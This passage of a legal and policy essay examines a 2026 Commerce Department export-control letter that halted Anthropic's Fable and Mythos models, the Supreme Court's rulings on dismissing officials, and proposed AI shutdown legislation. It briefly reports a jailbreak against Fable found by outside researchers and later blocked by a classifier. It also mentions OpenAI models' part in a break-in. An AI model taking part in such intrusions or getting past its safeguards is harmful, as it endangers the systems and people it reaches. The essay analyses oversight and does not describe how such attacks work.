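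The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* mentions reports of an earlier worry that organisations connected to China had gained access to Mythos. That worry would fit Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does, since the risk he cited was that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models.

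Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw depends partly on when the administration first contacted it. The person close to the company told Reuters that this happened on the Friday itself. If so, any refusal came within hours, in response to a spoken report, and it is hard to call that putting sales before safety. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier made Fable reject more harmless coding requests and took up to two and a half weeks to deliver. Anthropic could hardly have had it ready that afternoon, though it could have withdrawn the model while it worked.

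### From export law to an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters can normally check published rules to see whether a product needs a licence. An "is informed" letter instead imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, with no public rulemaking. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had applied export controls to the use of an AI model before.

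Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Under this section, the President leads a process in which several departments identify such technologies that are essential to national security. The Secretary then sets controls on those technologies, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The law also calls for a notice and comment period, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix.

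The section mentions letters like Lutnick's, but it ties them to technology that the departments have already identified. It is unclear whether they had identified these models. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

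The other provision, Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service. The text published by BIS names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds the countries on two other lists. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign country, including allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The order did not cover Americans, so a Chinese intelligence officer could evade it by posing as one. This weakens an argument the government could make for the order's breadth, that the officer could evade a ban on a few countries by posing as a Canadian customer.

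The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India.

### Whether using a model online is an export

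All of this applies only if Anthropic exports something when Claude answers a question from a customer abroad. That is doubtful, because three different things might count as the export.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, because they are the model itself and sending a copy abroad would resemble sending a secret blueprint. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. A control on weights would also be of little use to the government here, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. Rozenshtein points out that it would mostly affect the company's foreign employees and could lock out researchers needed to repair the flaw.

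Claude's answers do cross the border. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyber-attacks, so a sufficiently detailed answer about an attack might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers or any controlled item they would help to build. It would also be hard to justify a ban on all use this way, since a Canadian lawyer who asks Claude to edit a contract receives no information about cyber-attacks. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

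Lutnick's order depended on the remaining possibility, that access to the running model is itself an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

The deemed-export rule also requires a "release" of technology. When BIS revised the regulations in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either. Fable's users never see its weights, design or code, so the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to them.

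The government's strongest answer would be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. This can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the chance of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Claude one.

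That comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model. Even if a court accepted that distillation is a release, that finding would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was pending in the Senate when Lutnick wrote his letter, and it was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown reasonably infers that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, but the House may instead have wanted to remove doubt about a power BIS already had. The old advisory opinions are better evidence against Lutnick, because in them BIS was interpreting its own rules.

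The order's legal basis looks weak for ordinary customers and much stronger for employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein found it at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the basis for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

### Legion's lawsuit

The court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". "Existential" is hard to accept fully, because Legion had been able to use Fable for three days at most and Anthropic's previous models still worked.

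Legion's legal arguments were stronger. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company claimed that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted online, and that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him. It also argued that Claude's answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that a separate sanctions law protects from this kind of control. Arguments about the limits of the statute matter more than usual because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency.

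Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Lutnick lifted the controls before any ruling, and Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No court decided whether using a model online is an export. A future Secretary can therefore rely on the same theory to send another such letter, with the advantage that a company has already complied with one.

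### Who could have overruled Lutnick

The Commerce Secretary ordered the stop and Anthropic's engineers carried it out. The government had no technical means to switch Claude off, but the threat of prosecution was enough. Neither the trust nor the board could have kept Fable running during those 18 days without exposing the company to criminal penalties, so Anthropic's unusual governance made no difference.

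Only the President could remove Lutnick at short notice, and he needed no reason. Nothing in the public record shows that Trump told Lutnick what to do. But in February Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, so Lutnick must have known Trump's attitude to the company.

Nobody outside the executive branch reviewed the evidence before the order took effect. Afterwards, Lutnick reviewed his own decision, with advice from testers in his own department. The four members of Congress asked him what standard he had applied, whether he had tested rival models against it, and who in the administration would decide on restoring access. They could not lift the order themselves. Spencer Fane notes that even the letter ending the controls sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

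Lutnick could have published a standard for judging jailbreaks without revealing any of them. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability, because weaker models could already do the same. A government would want to set the thresholds itself, because companies have an interest in low scores.

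### The case for the order and the case against

The best argument for Lutnick's letter is that it could take effect quickly. If a jailbreak really had let anyone with an account hack at Mythos's level, attackers could have used it over the weekend, while a public rulemaking takes months. Pre-release review would not have solved the problem either, because the government had tested Fable before launch and the report that alarmed it came afterwards.

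Secrecy has a similar justification, because an order that described the flaw would have shown people how to exploit it. But it lasted only a few days. Anthropic described the technique in general terms the same night, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. By then, secrecy had mainly kept Anthropic from seeing the evidence against the company, which made the flaw harder to fix.

The order's short duration also counts in its favour. Anthropic lost its best models for less than three weeks and got them back with better safeguards, and customers could use older versions in the meantime. Lutnick eased the controls in stages as the talks progressed, as one would expect from an official worried about security. A government that wanted to punish the company could have kept the controls in place much longer.

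Critics nevertheless suspected favouritism. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Lutnick addressed his later letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, and Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides were keeping a personal quarrel out of their negotiations.

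Anthropic was not the only developer the government tried to restrict, which weakens this suspicion but does not remove it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. But that request concerned a model that was not yet public, whereas Anthropic received a binding order about one already in use. After what had happened to Anthropic, though, a developer might well hesitate to refuse such a request. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported.

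The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people protecting computer networks for two weeks. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who can then repair them. During those weeks, attackers could still use every rival model that could perform the tricks in Amazon's report. Two days after the government imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked it to lift them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also hurt allies' cyber capabilities. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

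A slower harm could come from companies telling the government less. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's product, the government learned of it, and the product was taken off the market. Developers who saw this may restrict outside testing or describe their own findings more vaguely. A competitor may conclude that a well-timed report can take a rival offline. Anthropic has since become more open, with a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and a promise to notify the government of serious ones. But it did so under threat of renewed controls, and other developers have made no such agreement with Lutnick.

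The order also worried foreign customers, who had lost a service overnight because of their nationality. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason to build European AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), present new models from China, Brazil and Japan in the following days as responses to the order. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can hardly have caused the Chinese release one day later, although it probably shaped the advertising. Their point about staff is more convincing. They estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some will have become citizens or permanent residents, but a long ban on the rest would have seriously slowed work on the models, including safety work.

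### Amodei's proposal for a blocking power

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had publicly called for the government to have a broadly similar power. In an essay on AI policy that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that a third-party assessment had found to present unacceptable risks. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the proposal as a reversal of Anthropic's earlier position and compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration's testing of medicines before sale.

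They also write that the administration invoked "exactly that authority" against Anthropic a few days later. That overstates the resemblance, as a comparison of the three arrangements from June shows.

| | Executive order of 2 June | Lutnick's letter of 12 June | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before release | After release | Mainly before release |
| Binding on the developer | No | Yes, with criminal penalties | Yes |
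| Evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | None set out for the company | Assessment by a third party |
| Protection against misuse | The developer can decline to take part | None before the order took effect | Measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

Anthropic repeated the demand on the night of the shutdown. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position was consistent, but it also suited the company, because one with a large safety staff can pass formal tests more easily than a small competitor.

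A third-party assessment would probably have helped Anthropic in June. An outside assessor could have given Amazon's prompts to GPT-5.5 and several older models, found the same vulnerabilities, and asked why only Fable had to be taken offline. But testing might take days, and a model with a dangerous flaw would stay available while the assessor worked. Amodei's proposal would need an addition for that case, such as a temporary stop that lapses unless an assessor or a judge confirms it within a few days.

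## The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on dismissing officials

Lutnick could take Fable 5 offline with a letter, and President Trump could dismiss Lutnick for any reason. Congress might prefer to give that kind of power to someone who is harder to dismiss, as it did when it created the FTC in 1914. The usual way to do this is to let the president dismiss an official only for cause. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted his last controls, the Supreme Court ended that protection for FTC commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on grounds that extend to most federal officials who can give a company orders. In a second case that day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

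### From a postmaster to a housing regulator

The US Constitution describes how the President appoints senior officials, but the only way of removing them it mentions is impeachment. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President, and lawyers have argued since 1789 about whether that power includes a right to dismiss officials.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) gave the President a broad right to dismiss officials. Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Court sided with Wilson, reasoning that a President cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose his helpers and remove those he can no longer answer for.

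Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court made an exception for the FTC because it thought the commission exercised "no part of the executive power". The justices saw it as assisting Congress by writing reports and the courts by recommending remedies. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court also accepted protection from dismissal for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials, because the protection did not interfere too much with the President's duties.

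The Court then began to narrow the exception. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) rejected two layers of protection at a board that oversees company auditors. Another agency could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the President could dismiss that agency's leaders only for cause. *Seila Law* (2020) ended protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises a small group of mortgage institutions, and held that an agency's narrow remit did not justify the protection. So even before 2026, Congress could not have put a protected director in charge of an office that supervised only a few AI developers. It still seemed able to protect the members of a multi-member commission from dismissal without cause.

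### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a Republican as chair and the former chair resigned, as is customary, which left the commission evenly split. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct, but told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, much as Roosevelt had told Humphrey.

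Slaughter sued, and a trial judge ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same protection at the same agency. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. It then ruled 6–3 for Trump.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone and that other officials only exercise it on his behalf, so he must be able to remove those he no longer trusts with it. Roberts's main historical evidence was the First Congress, which in 1789 accepted James Madison's view that removal belonged to the President. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the House had debated only whether the President had this power, never whether Congress could limit it. Roberts replied that these are the same question, because Congress cannot reduce a power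 that the Constitution grants, such as the power to pardon.

Roberts then pointed out that the FTC today writes binding rules, investigates companies, issues orders to them in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, classifies each of these as executive power that requires presidential control. An agency that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would be issuing the same kind of order. If Congress gave that power to a commission and protected its members from dismissal, courts would almost certainly strike down the protection.

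The ruling still allows officials to be protected from dismissal if their body exercises no executive power. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and Roberts cited an older case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as such help. He did not decide whether the ruling applies to the Fed or to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges.

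Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned about the ruling's effects. Congress gave these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes when it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control them, and a president who wants to keep that power can veto any bill to take it back, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Likewise, if Congress gives an official broad power to shut down AI models and later regrets how a president uses it, Congress will probably be unable to withdraw that power without that president's agreement.

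Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that accountability to the President is one value among several, and that elected politicians had long balanced it against stability and fair administration. A president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. She also argued that an agency's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Seven-year terms and limits on each party's seats mean little if the President can end a term in its second year or dismiss everyone from the other party. By June 2026, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

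She admitted that neither she nor the majority knew whether the change would make government more responsive or more oppressive. She wanted to leave the choice to Congress and the President because of that uncertainty.

### The Fed governor who kept her job

In August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the housing agency from the *Collins* case, accused the Fed governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump told her on 25 August that he was dismissing her, although her term runs until 2038. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices voted to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued.

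The Court decided the case mainly on procedure. Fed governors serve fixed terms of 14 years, and the President may remove them only "for cause". Since 1901 the Court had held that an official with that kind of tenure must receive notice and a hearing before being removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that an exchange of written arguments might be enough as a hearing. But Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and Trump had given her none of these.

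The government claimed that only the President could judge what counts as cause, and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would count. The Court rejected both claims. Cause depends at least partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would vote with that in mind. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or amounted to cause, so Trump may still be able to dismiss her after a proper hearing.

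*Cook* also makes protection against dismissal more useful than it was for Humphrey, whose estate won only back pay. The justices confirmed that a judge can keep a protected official in her job during the lawsuit if she seems likely to win, which matters far more than money for someone in charge of an off switch.

Since the Court had just ruled that the President could dismiss FTC commissioners at will, it had to explain why he could not do the same to Fed governors. Roberts relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of their directors. At the Second Bank, the President appointed and could remove only five of the 25. Alexander Hamilton had warned that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit. In Roberts's view, the Fed continues this tradition.

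The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between them, and Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the Fed's protection too if he had needed to decide the point. Sotomayor approved of protecting the Fed but asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Hamilton's worry applies quite well to AI. If companies suspect that a government stops models to punish their makers, they will distrust even a justified order. But the Court relied on 18th-century practice as well as Hamilton's reasons, and that practice offers no precedent for regulating AI.

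### The case for protecting whoever holds the switch

The constitutional rulings do not settle whether protection would be wise, which still matters to states, companies and other countries. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A president will sometimes want a model stopped, or kept running, for reasons other than its danger.
2. An official whom the president can dismiss at will tends to give him what he wants.
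3. Protection makes the official more willing to refuse.
4. No other safeguard does this as well.

Hegseth's reaction to the June order gives some support to the first premise. Gorsuch describes a more general danger, in which a business that is out of favour survives one agency's investigation and then faces new rules and prosecutions from others under the same president. More often, though, commercial pressure favours keeping a doubtful model running, because a president may want economic growth and a lead over China. A defender of presidential control can answer that voters would also blame the President for a catastrophe, but that incentive is weak when the catastrophe may come after he has left office.

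Few people dispute the second premise. The majority in *Cook* accepted it when they worried that the threat of dismissal would influence a governor's votes. The majority in *Slaughter* relied on the same effect but approved of it, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the effect is good.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because protection only preserves the judgement of whoever gets the job. Gorsuch recalls that Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Sotomayor concedes that the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next while its members were still protected. Protection can also stop a careful president from removing a reckless official whom a predecessor appointed. It therefore gives only partial independence and makes the original appointment more important. It still has some effect,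 since otherwise Roosevelt and Trump would not have needed to dismiss anybody.

In answer to the fourth premise, judges can review a stop and Congress can require written reasons for it. Those safeguards work well against a stop ordered for bad reasons. They do much less when a model is dangerous and the President wants it left alone, because there is no order to review. Stopping the model then requires an official who is willing to act against his wishes and who stays in office after doing so. This is the best argument for protecting officials from dismissal, and it is stronger for AI than for most subjects because failing to stop a dangerous model could do so much harm.

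### The case against

Opponents of protection rely on three claims:

1. Switching off a system that millions of people use is a political decision, so it should belong to someone voters can remove.
2. An emergency requires speed, and a single chain of command is fastest.
3. Industry can win over a protected regulator, and then nobody can dismiss that regulator.

Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, strongly states the democratic objection to protecting officials from dismissal. Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on regulators, she describes protected officials as able to set policy, enforce it and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power". This is overstated, because courts could overturn the FTC's decisions and Congress controlled its budget. The main objection still holds, because voters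 could punish nobody if a protected official's decision to stop an AI system proved disastrous. Elections are a poor way to judge one decision among thousands, though, and a president in his second term cannot stand again. Congress can also give voters a say earlier, by writing into law what counts as dangerous enough to stop.

Protecting an official from dismissal slows decisions less than handing them to a committee. A single protected official can sign an order as quickly as an unprotected one. Protection causes delay when the official refuses to sign and the President thinks the refusal is a mistake. After *Cook*, the President would have to give notice, hear a response and show a serious failing before dismissing the official, and an honest disagreement about a model's risk would probably not qualify. Congress could reduce this problem by letting more than one official order a temporary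 stop, though this would cause more false alarms.

Capture by industry is a serious risk in AI because regulators need technical experts, and most of those experts work for the companies. Humphrey's ties to the timber business show that officials protected from dismissal can be captured too. But letting the President dismiss officials at will solves this problem only if the President is less open to influence than they are. Companies that can spend millions winning over a commission can also spend them on the White House, where they have to persuade only one person. Rules on conflicts of interest and later employment would address capture more directly than either granting or removing protection from dismissal.

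On balance, protection from dismissal is most valuable when an official needs to order a stop that the President opposes. It is least necessary for preventing a stop that he wants, because courts can prevent one too. After *Slaughter*, Congress still has most of its tools for preventing a wrongful stop, but it has lost its best tool for ordering a stop against the President's wishes.

### What a US designer can still build

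| Design | Under the 2026 rulings | Check on a wrongful stop | Help when the President opposes a needed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected federal commission that orders stops | Forbidden | Strong | Strong |
| Protected body that finds facts and gives advice | Permitted if it has no executive power | Some, through publicity | Some, through publicity |
| Body modelled on the Fed | Open, but unlikely to survive | Strong | Strong |
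| Orders issued by a federal court | Permitted | Strong | Little, unless someone outside the executive can bring the case |
| Written findings, joint signature, expiry dates, reports to Congress | Permitted | Moderate | Little |
| Protection for junior federal officials | Open | Some | Some, if they can report what they know |
| State body | Permitted, since Article II covers only the federal government | Depends on the state | Strong, unless federal law overrides it |

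An advisory body could have been useful in June, when Anthropic had to make its own comparison with rival models. Congress could set up a permanent team of testers for such work, with long terms and protection from dismissal. But a law that obliged the Commerce Secretary to stop any model the testers called dangerous might fail under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In that case, the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, calculated spending cuts that the President had to impose, and the Court treated the calculation as executive power. Even a purely investigative body may be at risk, because Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies whose independence the ruling may end. The testers would be safest reporting to Congress and relying on its power to demand evidence.

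A body modeled on the Fed would need a precedent from the founding period. The Congressional Research Service expects judges to look for one when they consider other agencies, and calls the Fed the only exception so far. A designer could imitate the early banks' structure by letting AI companies own the body and choose most of its directors, but that would invite the capture that opponents of removal protection fear. Alternatively, Congress could give the Fed itself the power to stop AI systems in the banks it supervises. Sotomayor asks what happens if Congress adds new functions to the Fed, and the majority does not answer, so this would be a large gamble with the central bank's independence.

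Federal judges are much safer from dismissal, since they hold office for life and the President cannot dismiss them. Congress could require a judge's approval before a stop takes effect, as US workplace safety law does. Courts can act quickly. Cook obtained her injunction 15 days after her dismissal, and Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued. When the danger is immediate, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours.

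A judge cannot act until somebody brings a case. Chief Justice Roberts places the decision to sue on the government's behalf at the core of executive power, so a president who opposes shutting down a model can tell his officials not to seek a court order. Congress could let private people sue, as some environmental laws do, but they would have to show an injury of their own, which is difficult before a model has harmed anyone.

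Limiting the order itself is the most cautious option. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. Congress could therefore require the Commerce Secretary to publish findings, obtain a second department's signature and report to Congress within days. It could also make every stop lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. The second signature would be a weaker check than it appears if the President can dismiss both signatories. A committee that received the report could not veto the order, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court struck down laws that let part of Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law.

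Most of these rules make it harder to stop a model. To make it easier, Congress could put the burden on whoever wants the model running. For example, it could write the danger threshold into law, make a stop automatic once a company's own tests show that a model has crossed it, and require published findings before an official may lift the stop. A president could still press officials for a lenient finding, but they would have to sign it.

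Voting rules are less reliable than they used to be. Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission, allows each party at most three seats, and requires four votes for a stop. Under the old law, the President's three allies would have needed at least one opponent to agree. Now he can dismiss both opponents. If the law always requires four votes, the dismissals leave too few members to order a stop. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can order any stop by themselves. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements, but under the four-vote rule the commission would still be unable to order a stop.

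Junior officials run the government's tests and would be the first to notice if a superior misreported the results. In 1886, the Court accepted protection from dismissal for some lower-ranking officers. *Slaughter* does not overrule that decision, but its reasoning, that all executive power must answer to the President, has no obvious limit. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the logic extends to lower-ranking officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the breadth of the ruling struck her, and the newspaper reports that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The administration can also bypass the protection without a court ruling. Civil-service law exempts some policy-making posts, and Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that category.

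States have the most freedom. Roberts recounts that after independence most states had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and that the framers of the federal Constitution deliberately rejected this model. A state may still choose it if its own constitution allows. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated OpenAI's restructuring, are elected, and no president can dismiss them. A state commission with the power to order a shutdown could therefore act against the President's wishes, which makes California's plan more significant than its territory alone would suggest. However, Congress could end this independence by overriding state laws.

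### The officials who hold the federal levers now

*Slaughter* changed less than its reputation suggests about who controls the existing powers over frontier AI. The two officials who have used those powers against Anthropic run ordinary executive departments, and presidents could dismiss such officials at will long before 2026.

| Official | Power that could affect a frontier AI system | Can the President dismiss the official at will? |
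|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Export licence letters, as in June 2026 | Yes, before and after *Slaughter* |
| Secretary of War | Excluding a supplier from military systems and contracts | Yes, before and after *Slaughter* |
| FTC commissioners | Rules, orders and lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, since *Slaughter* |
| Head of the Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and advice | Yes |
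| Federal judges | Blocking or ordering a stop once somebody brings a case | No |

The main change is at the FTC. If a company misled customers about a model's safety, the commission could sue and seek an order affecting how the company sold the model. Before the ruling, the commissioners could refuse a president who wanted such a case brought against a company he disliked, or dropped against one he favoured. A commissioner who refuses now risks dismissal. The President can also dismiss the head of the Department of Homeland Security, which would hold the proposed emergency power.

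The Super Intelligence Force is the newest federal body in this area. On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A few days earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence." Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

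The Force has no announced power to order anyone to stop a model. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordinating the federal response and notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

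The group's influence comes from its members' other jobs and its direct access to the President. Ferguson can propose a case at the FTC, and Michael can advise Hegseth to exclude a supplier. Lutnick is not in the published lists of members, although his department can act fastest and has the government's model testers. He would still find it hard to ignore the group's recommendations, because it reports to the President, who can dismiss him.

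Trump can also remove any member of the Force. Vance is a partial exception, because a president cannot dismiss an elected vice president. In *Slaughter*, Roberts considered almost the same situation, a 1790 commission that managed the national debt and included the Vice President. He concluded that the President could have removed the Vice President from the commission but not from office.

If the Force had to recommend a stop, its members would face pressure from both sides. Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as STL.News reports. The Force is due to examine how companies and agencies report AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Any new power to stop a model would therefore have to come from Congress or a state.

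## Proposed emergency shutdown powers in Congress and California

Lutnick had to base his June order on export law because Congress has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. Two House members proposed one in July 2026, and a senator proposed a different version in September. In November, California's governor released a plan for a state power. None had become law by late November. The proposals differ on who should decide to stop a model and whether the model must already have done something wrong.

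### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives put forward the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu is a Democrat from California and Nathaniel Moran a Republican from Texas. The bill would give an emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber-defence. The department would get no access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the company would carry out the Secretary's order itself.

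The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, so a developer that spent $300 million on computing but earned only $100 million would fall outside the bill. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

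If the revenue test applies to each model separately, OpenAI would not be covered for GPT-5.6 until 2027, because the model came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably avoid this odd result by combining revenue from all of a company's large models.

The Secretary could also fix the problem, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the models' abilities, their importance for national security and how companies release their weights. These updates keep the law current, but they also let an official whom the President can dismiss decide which companies the law covers.

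### When the Secretary could order a stop

Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from producing answers, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report an incident to the department within 15 days of learning about it.

When writing the detailed rule, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing the model, running it on fewer machines, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These steps closely follow the options that O'Brien and colleagues set out in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections".

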